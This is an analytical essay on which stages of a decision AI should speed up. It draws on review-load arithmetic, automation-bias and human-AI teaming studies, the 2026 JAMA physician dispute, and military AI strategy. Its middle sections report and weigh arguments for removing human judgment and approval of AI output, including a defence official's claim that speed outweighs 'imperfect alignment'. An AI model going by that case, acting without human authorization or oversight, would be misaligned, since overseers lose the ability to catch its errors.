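# Which stages of a decision AI should speed up and which should stay slow

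## The stages of a decision and what speeding one up does to the rest

An organisation rarely decides anything in one step. Before a bank lends money or a patent office grants a patent, people collect facts, interpret them and weigh the options, and someone with the authority to approve the decision does so. Other people then carry it out. Artificial intelligence (AI) can shorten each of these steps. A language model can read a hundred pages in seconds and draft a summary, a ranking or a recommendation, and some systems then act on their drafts. People disagree about how much of this speed they want. Some want it everywhere, some want it only in the paperwork before a choice, and some would set the pace according to how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

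The disagreement is hard to settle one step at a time because the steps depend on one another. For example, a bank that writes up loan applications twice as fast also changes the workload of the people who read them.

### One loan, five stages

*Retrieval* means finding and collecting the information a decision needs. *Synthesis* means combining that information into a picture, summary, ranking or draft recommendation. Together, these two stages make up *preparation*. *Judgment* means weighing the options and settling what should be done. *Authorization* means that someone with the authority permits the decision to go ahead, and *execution* means carrying it out.

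Suppose the owner of a bakery asks a bank for $200,000 to open a second shop. In the retrieval stage, a bank employee collects her tax returns, account statements, credit history and a valuation of the building she offers as security. In the synthesis stage, an analyst uses these documents to estimate how much cash the bakery produces and how much of it goes toward her existing debts, adds a risk score, and writes a two-page memo, perhaps with a draft recommendation. In the judgment stage, a loan officer reads the memo and decides whether the bank should lend, how much and on what terms. The officer may conclude that the plan is foolish even though the figures are sound.

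The officer's opinion does not yet bind the bank. American examiners who follow the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)'s *RMS Manual of Examination Policies* (2024) look for a written lending policy that states the lending authority of each loan officer and any loan committee, and the board's role in ratifying or approving loans. So the baker's loan may need a signature from someone who has never met her. Under *Delegation of Authority*, a rule of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), relationship managers, credit approvers and the operations staff who process a loan must have clearly separate duties, and a bank may tie lending authority to the borrower's risk rating. Once the right person has signed, the bank draws up the contract, registers its claim on the building and pays out the money.

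Software can run several of these stages together. In *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*, Quirini, Guerra and Mariani (2025) propose a design in which a scoring system returns "approve", "reject" or "refer" for each applicant, and a language model then checks that result against the bank's policies and the regulations. An "approve" result combines synthesis and judgment. The bank's rules determine whether it also counts as authorization or is only advice.

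### The four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, divided decisions into similar stages long before language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A designer can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A bank might use software to fetch every document while an analyst still works out the cash flow by hand. Because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge any such mix first by its effect on human performance, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

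Information acquisition corresponds closely to retrieval, information analysis to synthesis, and action implementation to execution. Decision and action selection covers judgment, but there is no separate function for authorization. Permission appears at most as a setting on the scale for decision selection, where a system that acts only after a person agrees is less automatic than one that acts without asking. This may cause no problems for an operator at a control panel, because the person who chooses the action is usually authorized to take it.

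In a bank or a government office, judging and authorizing can each happen without the other. The loan officer judges an application but has no power to authorize the loan. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, worried about the opposite case, in which someone authorizes a decision that nobody has judged. The witness used the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that an algorithm makes and a human looks over for three to five seconds. The witness would call human involvement meaningful only when the person has enough time, training and support to understand the decision.

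Jamieson and Skraaning reject more of the framework. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they call the predictive value of such models questionable and dispute that the models help anyone design highly automated systems. Their objection applies to forecasts of how people will perform when a designer automates a given function, which are a matter for experiment. The comparison with the five stages uses the four functions only as names for parts of the work, so the objection doesn't affect it.

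### What "faster" can mean

A bank that promises faster loans may mean that an applicant waits less time for an answer, that the bank decides more applications in a day, or that each application takes less of a loan officer's attention. One software purchase can achieve all three, which is why people confuse them in arguments, but the bank can achieve any one without the others. For example, if a baker's application sits in an inbox for eight days and then takes three hours of work, software that clears the inbox overnight can shorten her wait by a week without changing the three hours of work.

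A loss of attention is especially easy to mistake for a gain in speed, because both shorten the time a task takes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, approves it without checking and finishes in six. Lijo would count the twenty-eight-minute difference as postponed work, which somebody has to do when the wrong figures come to light.

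In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

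More changes went through, and the target was within reach by the tenth month, but each change got less attention and the wait grew. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to about 21 percent, while the share approved silently stayed near half. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 22 percent longer from start to finish than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is a correlation, since the label may pick out harder work, but it fits what He and colleagues saw across the company, where writing sped up and work piled up for the people who had to read it.

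### Review time per item

The pile-up is a matter of division:

review time per item = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ items

AI affects this formula only through the last term. Faster preparation raises the number of items, so the time for each must fall unless the organisation hires or turns work away. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) rearranges the same constraint so that the number of items multiplied by the review time each needs must not exceed the time the reviewers have. When it does, some items go unreviewed or all get a less thorough review, and more errors pass.

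An example with invented numbers shows how steep the effect can be. Ten reviewers each work 480 minutes a day, or 4,800 minutes in total. Two percent of the items they receive contain an error. A reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a faulty item finds the error with probability 1 − exp(−*t*/30), which is 63 percent for half an hour and 98 percent for two hours.

| Items a day | Minutes for each | Errors among them | Chance of missing an error | Errors that pass each day |
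|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 0.8 | 1.8% | 0.015 |
| 160 | 30 | 3.2 | 37% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 20 | 85% | 17 |

At 40 items a day, an error gets past the reviewers about once in 68 working days. At 1,000 items a day, 17 errors get past them daily. Two increases multiply to produce this rise. Twenty-five times as many errors arrive, and each is about 47 times as likely to get past the reviewers, even though the reviewers are no worse than before.

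Their manager may well notice nothing wrong. Naito points out that an institution sees only the errors it catches. In this example the number caught rises from about 0.8 a day to about 3, so the department looks almost four times as productive by that measure.

The curve in the example comes from search theory. Lijo, who applies it to checking AI drafts, traces it to work by Koopman in 1946. It describes a searcher who keeps up an even effort and has no clue to where the object is hidden, so each further minute reduces by the same proportion the chance that the object is still undiscovered. The 30 is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error when there is one. The example also assumes that no item has more than one error that matters, that reviewers only review, divide their time equally among items and never tire, and that the error rate stays at 2 percent and errors stay equally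 hard to find however many items arrive. Some of these assumptions make the reviewers look better than they would be in practice, since real people tire. Equal division makes them look worse, because a department that can tell risky items from routine ones will spend more time on the risky ones and do better than the table shows. A different curve would change the numbers but not the direction of the result, as long as a longer look gives a better chance of finding the error.

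To bring the errors back down by giving each of the 1,000 items two hours of review, the department would need 250 reviewers. They would still miss about 0.37 errors a day, because more items contain more errors. With ten reviewers, the AI's error rate would have to fall from one in 50 items to about one in 58,000 to return missed errors to the old figure. The bank could also make errors easier to find by linking each number to the document it came from. If the average time to find an error fell from 30 minutes to 1.2, ten reviewers would do as well as the 250.

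Lijo thinks this last remedy is underrated. Suppose a worker weighs the minutes spent checking against the minutes lost to errors that escape. The worker then does best to stop checking once the AI's error rate falls below κ/(*c* − *R*), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find an error, *c* the minutes somebody loses later to an escaped error, and *R* the minutes it takes to repair one in time. With κ at 5, *c* at 600 and *R* at 10, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, the worker lets errors through at the threshold rate, whether the AI errs in 2 percent of its drafts or in 10, because the worker checks for less time as the AI improves. Easier checking reduces κ, which lowers both the threshold and the rate of escaped errors. This result is derived for an ideal worker, not observed in real ones, but it is a reason to doubt the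 common hope that a better model alone will reduce errors in the final output.

Evidence on how time pressure affects people comes from the US patent office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions, each of which cut the hours allowed for an application by about 10 to 15 percent. After a promotion, the same examiner tended to scrutinise less and grant more. Promotions change more than the time allowed, so this doesn't prove that the shorter time was the cause, but the mechanism is plausible. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the law presumes an application meets the requirements when it arrives, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a ground for refusal has to grant it. Even these examiners spend 19 hours on the average application,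 far more than 4.8 minutes. Where the presumption is against the applicant, hurried review should lead to wrongful refusals instead, because a loan officer with no time to think can refuse every baker whose case needs thought.

The software company's results are harder to reconcile with the arithmetic. If thinner review had let many more faulty changes through, developers should have had to reverse more of them, but the share of changes reversed declined slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that reversals are a coarse measure, which misses defects and incidents that nobody answers with a reversal. The company had meanwhile extended automated review from about 19 to about 84 percent of changes, a safeguard that the ten imaginary reviewers do not have. So the formula determines how much time people can give to each item, but how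 much harm follows depends on what other safeguards are in place.

Hiring more reviewers can delay the bottleneck, though perhaps not for long. Naito shows that if the load on reviewers grows by 30 percent a year, doubling their capacity delays it by 2.6 years. The argument applies where anyone can submit, as with patents, court filings and scientific papers. A hospital whose staff use AI on their own patients may keep up because it controls its caseload.

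### What the reader does with a finished draft

So far the reviewers have used every minute they had. Faster preparation can also change how they use them.

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who over-trust automated outputs, stop keeping up their own understanding of the task, and so miss the machine's errors. The loan officer has an hour to review the baker's memo but spends five minutes on it because the last fifty memos were fine. In Lijo's model, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per task once the extra errors are counted.

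*Anchoring* is staying too close to the first answer one has seen, and it can affect even an officer who scrutinises everything. If the AI proposes a loan of $200,000, the officer might work through the file, judge the amount too high and settle on $180,000, when the same file without a proposal would have led to $120,000. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, attribute the problem to the order of work. When a system analyses the case and makes a recommendation, the person starts from that recommendation and reasons backwards to decide whether it makes sense.

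*Friction* is a delay or extra step that a designer adds on purpose so that people think before they act. Software designers usually treat such steps as faults, but Holmberg and colleagues want designers to use them at the points where people are likely to disengage. One kind, *cognitive forcing*, makes a person reason, for example by requiring an answer before showing the AI's. Whether friction has this effect has to be tested in experiments, but a pause does reduce the time for review, because it comes out of the same 4,800 minutes. At 1,000 items a day, a compulsory one-minute wait leaves 3.8 minutes to review each item. If reviewers don't use the wait to think about the item, the formula predicts that the errors that pass will rise from 17.0 a day to 17.6.

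### Three answers

People can accept all of this and still conclude that AI should speed up every stage, including judgment and authorization. If human time is the bottleneck, the argument goes, machines should check machines instead. Naito objects that somebody must then verify the checker. The dispute depends on how many errors human reviewers catch and how much their delays harm people, such as a baker who loses her lease while waiting for a committee.

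Another conclusion is that AI should speed up only preparation, and that the time saved should go to the people who judge. An organisation would then have to hold down the number of items when it could raise it, which the software company did not do. It would also need a reliable way to separate preparation from judgment. Anchoring makes that separation doubtful, because whoever leaves one of the baker's debts out of the summary has settled part of the question before the loan officer opens the file.

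The remaining answer is to set the pace by stakes and reversibility. A bank might extend a small overdraft in seconds but take weeks to decide on a foreclosure. Holmberg and colleagues lean this way when they accept high automation where little is at stake or time is short. Defenders of this answer have to show that someone can sort decisions correctly before making them, and that many small, reversible decisions will not add up to a large, irreversible one. They also have to show that people who are made to wait will use the time to think.

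## The case for speeding up every stage

The case for using AI to shorten every stage of every decision combines separate arguments from doctors and investors who expect AI to outdo physicians, psychologists who distrust expert judgment, and military leaders who fear a faster enemy. Hardly anyone makes the whole case explicitly, but these groups all suspect that human judgment and authorization often take time without improving decisions.

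### People who wait

A baker may lose her lease while a loan committee considers her application, and a patient may suffer worse harm while waiting for a doctor. In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that in the thinking parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their evidence includes a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care by physicians.

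Delay harmed people in the slower group even if nobody made a mistake that an auditor would record, so people who count only wrong decisions tend to overlook this harm. On this argument, a human step is worth keeping only if it prevents more harm than people suffer while they wait for it. However, much of the delay behind the insulin result may have come from the gap between appointments rather than from the doctors' thinking, and a clinic could close that gap and keep the doctor.

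### Formulas, experts and noise

The psychologist Paul Meehl raised a different doubt in 1954, when he compared predictions about people made by an expert's judgment with predictions made by putting the same facts into a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recall that about 20 such comparisons existed at the time, and that the formula did as well as the expert or better in every one. Grove later gathered 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as 60 percent correct against 50.

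Grove and Meehl would use the formula even when it is only as accurate as human judgment, because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. Later work on hiring and admissions also favors formulas. According to the abstract of a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, combining the data by formula rather than by judgment improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50 percent.

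Bankers, like psychologists, have predicted less accurately than a statistical method. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study in which loan officers read the finances of 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt. They were right 74 percent of the time, and a statistical method was right 82 percent of the time. In the few settings where researchers had let experts see the formula's answer and try to improve on it, the experts did worse than the formula alone.

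Another study in the same review counts against having machines prepare and people judge. Pathologists rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features, then gave each biopsy an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists were useful for retrieval, but the formula did the synthesis better than they did.

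But these results are about prediction, and a bank that knows the baker's chance of default must still decide how much risk to take. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone choosing an action relies on a prediction of what it will do. That is true, but it doesn't settle how to value the outcomes. Their formulas also had a measured record of success, and a language model's recommendations deserve the same trust only where someone has measured how well they turn out.

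Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein add that experts judging the same case disagree far more than their employers suppose. They call this unwanted variation *noise*. According to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business, 828 executives expected expert judgments to vary by about 10 percent. When two of the three gave an insurance company's underwriters identical policies to price, the median difference was 55 percent. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter priced the policy, and it is not clear that more time would have helped.

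A formula removes this variation because it gives the same answer to the same facts. But it can also repeat one mistake in every case, whereas different underwriters would have made different mistakes. Unlike a formula, a language model can give different answers to the same question.

### When the person makes the machine worse

Even if people are slower and less accurate than a machine, they might still catch its mistakes. The best-known test of this idea is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 results in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of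 whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of people and AI fell short by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was 0.19 ahead. That gain is not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task is. The combination was 0.46 ahead of people alone when people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 behind the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

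Two tasks from one of these experiments show both effects. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent when they saw the AI's answer, but the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. When they had to identify birds, help from an AI that was also 73 percent accurate raised their accuracy from 81 percent to 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

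A person with the last word corrects some of the AI's wrong answers and spoils some of its right ones. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects and *o* the share of its right answers that the person overrules, the person raises accuracy only when

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *o*

Suppose a person corrects half of an AI's errors. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the person improves accuracy only if they overrule fewer than about one in 18 of its right answers. If it is right 99.9 percent of the time, the limit is one in 2,000. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argues that the better AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor's correction is itself the error. As AI improves, people may also correct a smaller share of its errors. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do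 Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less ready to correct it.

The 2024 figures are out of date because they come mostly from systems that predate generative AI. They were also less settled than their fame suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments.

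So the shortfall has persisted despite the change in technology. The measured shortfall may be somewhat too large, because the researchers pick the best performer after seeing the scores, which partly reflect luck, while an organisation has to choose in advance. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers say they can't tell whether this division of labour was the cause.

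Other results go against the pattern. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved on their own scores even on questions the AI could not solve. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems beat groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because the two made different mistakes. Models stronger than GPT-4o make fewer mistakes for people to correct. Still, these studies show that people can improve on an AI's results, and they suggest that the benefit depends largely on whether the person contributes a separate opinion or a veto.

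### The quarrel over physicians

The *JAMA* essay turned this statistical pattern into a public dispute in August 2026. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to work without a doctor in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030, for tasks such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing a treatment. They also argue that doctors assigned to catch the AI's mistakes will probably "worsen rather than improve" its results, which they call a paradox. Medical Economics notes that co-author Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and that his father, co-author Vinod Khosla, has invested in it and in OpenAI. Those interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

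The American Medical Association answered within days. Its chief executive, John Whyte, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. He is defending the profession's role more than disputing the accuracy figures. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol instead challenged the evidence, calling the claim unproven because the studies did not come from real-world medicine.

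Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, explains that hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, do not always leave patients healthier. A recent trial in Kenya found that AI improved paperwork but did not reduce treatment failures. Emanuel concedes that few studies took place in real clinics, and says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment has deterred them. Ranji and Emanuel can both be right. The experiments support the claim that if an AI is consistently better than a person, giving that person a veto tends to lower the AI's accuracy. Emanuel and colleagues have yet to show that AI is consistently better with real patients.

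### "Speed wins"

The argument for speed is most urgent in war, where delaying a decision gives the enemy more time to act. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which its secretary, Pete Hegseth, calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". He tells his commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. One of his projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

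Two months later, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, credited AI with turning "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (The Washington Post, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*).

Neither man quite argues for speeding up every stage. Much of Hegseth's memorandum concerns how fast the department adopts new software, for example by fielding the latest models within 30 days of release. Cooper promised in the same statement that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But the case for speed can extend to that decision too. Once preparation takes seconds, human approval becomes the slowest step, and a commander who keeps it has to worry that an opponent without it will act faster.

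Suppose both sides drop it. Neither is now faster than the other, and both have less time to notice a mistake. If the advantage of being faster outweighs the harm from the extra mistakes, each side does better by speeding up, regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Trading firms that compete to be first face a similar problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Post after the strike on a school in Minab that a faster war needs checks on the targets people nominate.

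Hegseth would presumably answer that the race exists whether or not the United States likes it, and that a side that slows down alone loses. That is a fair objection to unilateral delay. But it shows only that restraint needs an agreement both sides can verify, not that speed is good, and it is no reason to speed up decisions where there is no opponent.

### Rare cases

Meehl himself gave the classic objection to relying on a formula, which may predict that a man will go to the cinema when the psychologist knows he has just broken his leg. An AI can be better on average and still fail in such cases. In 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are unusual, an AI that errs in 1 percent of the ordinary cases and 80 percent of the unusual ones would make 179 mistakes. An expert who errs in 5 percent of both would make 500. The AI would still do more harm overall if a mistake in an unusual case were more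 than about five times as harmful as one in an ordinary case.

Meehl replied that mental health professionals rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg, as the encyclopedia entry *Paul E. Meehl* explains. Grove and Meehl add that a formula can lose some accuracy when applied to a new population and still beat the local experts, who face the same unfamiliar patients. Some evidence supports them. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike those it had learned from.

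Experts have also lost advantages they once had. Dawes and colleagues mention an intensive-care specialist who had examined the patients and made better predictions than a scoring system, but they note that a newer version of the system had overtaken such judgment. Anyone who defends human judgment with broken-leg exceptions therefore has to show that people can recognise them without finding too many.

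### Who answers for the decision

An accuracy score also leaves out the responsibility a person takes on by authorizing something. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot bear responsibility". *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

People who favour speed can reply that a signature means little when the signer cannot check the work. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to put a doctor in the loop when the AI was right the last 20 times, and then let the patient sue the doctor when it goes wrong. A bank could instead have its board approve a lending rule, let software apply the rule to each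 baker, and answer for the results as an institution. This would be quicker for the baker and perhaps more honest. But the board would still have to judge and authorize the rule, and nobody has given a reason for it to do so quickly.

### What would refute the view

The bird result is evidence against speeding up every stage, since accuracy was 17 points higher when people made the final decision than when the AI worked alone. Defenders of the claim can answer that the AI was weak and that people will improve on better models less often. Refuting that answer would take evidence from current models on tasks where AI alone already outperforms people. Researchers would randomly assign real cases either to AI alone or to AI plus a person with enough time to review its decision and the power to overrule it. They would include enough unusual cases to measure, and would compare the final outcomes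 for people, including harm from waiting. If the cases with human review turned out better, and continued to do so with each new model, the claim would be false for that kind of decision. For military decisions, the evidence would have to come from exercises against a capable opponent in which the side that kept human approval lost no more battles and struck fewer wrong targets.

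## The case for fast preparation and slow human decisions

The most common answer is that AI should retrieve and synthesize information as fast as it can, while people judge and authorize in their own time. The bank's software would collect the baker's tax returns overnight and draft the memo. The loan officer would then have a morning to review the file without rushing, and whoever signs off on the loan today would still do so.

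Agreement that humans should make the decision is widest where mistakes would be worst. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that nearly everyone wants a human to decide on any use of nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China jointly endorsed this position in 2024. They presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to alert his superiors to an apparent American missile launch because he believed, correctly, that the computerised warning was false.

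Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), published during the war with Iran, made the same point about ordinary weapons. Its headline said the technology "doesn't lessen the need for human judgment", but a caption under the headline describes AI helping American forces to "find and choose" targets. Choosing a target is more than preparation, so people who agree on the principle can still disagree about where preparation ends.

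Supporters give three reasons for using AI to speed up preparation while people still decide slowly. People cope badly when a machine that has been making their decisions fails, some questions have no answer that anyone could use to check the machine's choice, and someone must be accountable for the action taken.

### When the machine breaks down

Human-factors researchers use the term *lumberjack effect* to mean that automating more of a task improves performance while the machine is reliable but worsens it when the machine fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The degree of automation, or DOA, rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more within one stage. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a navigation aid for surgeons. A more automated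 aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them in more trouble when it fails.

The main evidence for the effect is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues (2014). Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, which the researchers classified using the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the versions of the machine within each experiment from least to most automated and people's results from worst to best, treating results as tied when the difference was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

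| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these except the workload figure were statistically significant. The result that matters most here comes from six experiments that compared machines that only gathered and analysed information with machines that also selected an action. Among these six, tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, and so can take over when they have to.

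This boundary falls almost exactly where supporters of slow human decisions would like it, except that in this research a machine crosses it as soon as it recommends a course of action. A memo that sets out the baker's income and debts is on the safe side unless it ends with a recommendation such as "lend $200,000", although most banks would call it preparation either way.

The −0.90 is also based on limited evidence. Only two of the six experiments have a figure for performance after a breakdown, −0.82 in one and −1 in the other, and the same three researchers ran both. Tau doesn't measure the size of a loss, either. A tau of −1 means that recovery was significantly worse with every step up in automation, but the difference could be a few seconds' delay or a disaster.

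In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. Banks have more to fear from a memo that arrives on time with a wrong figure. The meta-analysis counted errors of that kind, such as following bad advice, as signs of poor awareness, and the relation it found for awareness was much weaker.

Even if the boundary is real, how much it matters depends on what failure costs. Suppose automating the choice gains *G* in each case where the machine works and loses *L* in each case where it fails, and it fails with probability *p*. Leaving the choice to a person is then better on average only if

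*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the machine fails once in 1,000 cases, the loss from a failure has to be more than 999 times the gain from a success to outweigh the benefit of automation. That is easy to imagine in a nuclear power plant but not for a small overdraft. The meta-analysis also doesn't show that automation below the boundary is safe, because each increase seemed to add some risk. On this evidence, speeding up preparation is still less risky than speeding up the decision itself.

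A flight experiment supports this division even when the automation works. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots made more tracking errors when they did everything by hand than under either form of automation. But they responded faster while monitoring when they kept the release decision than when the computer did everything. The paper therefore recommends, on performance grounds alone, leaving weapon release to pilots.

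### Results that do not fit

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes an older experiment that complicates this. Thirty people controlled a simulation, and the experiment varied whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and implemented it. The automation failed several times.

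While the automation worked, people gained most from having the computer take over implementation, which corresponds to execution. When it failed, they recovered worse than if they had been implementing the choices themselves. So an organisation that leaves judgment and authorization to people but automates the stages before and after may still have nobody who can carry out a decision when the software is down.

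Performance was significantly worse when a person and a computer generated options together than when either generated them alone. Having an analyst and an AI draft the terms of a baker's loan together may therefore work less well than leaving the drafting to the AI. But if the AI drafts the terms alone, the loan officer can choose only among the options it generated.

People reported less workload and were more aware of the situation when the computer selected the option, though overall performance improved only slightly. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the boundary, which predicts the reverse. A likely explanation is that handing over the choice freed attention, which participants could give to the situation because they had no other task. A loan officer with fifty more files would probably turn to those instead. If so, the damage comes from how people use the time that automation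 saves, and an organisation could prevent some of it by controlling their workload.

### Students and nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models have any predictive value, and they object to the experiments behind the meta-analysis. Only four of the 18 experiments included people who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The relation between automation and routine performance was strongly negative in one of the four, absent in two and perfectly positive in the other. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning allow that the model may well describe what students do in a laboratory after a few hours' training, but they say designers of complex systems need something more.

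Practitioners have also had trouble with levels of automation. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of the levels but dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found the idea of levels useful, and nobody did. These examples are evidence against ranking whole systems from less to more automated. They are weaker evidence against the simpler claim that choosing an action differs from analysing information, because a pilot could accept that distinction and still reject the ranking.

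Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect with professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, by hand and with three degrees of computer support. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with automation instead of falling as predicted, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

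Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed, while the computer support that was supposed to cause the trouble kept working. The researchers had no measure of routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance during failures. They judged awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. Finally, the operators rated themselves as more out of touch as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

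The objections about awareness and the missing comparison are the strongest, because without those measurements the experiment leaves half of the effect untested. The objection about the valve is weaker, since real automation often fails when something in the plant stops it from continuing. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and call its application to such work an open question. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, had already argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could address some of the doubts about using it in design.

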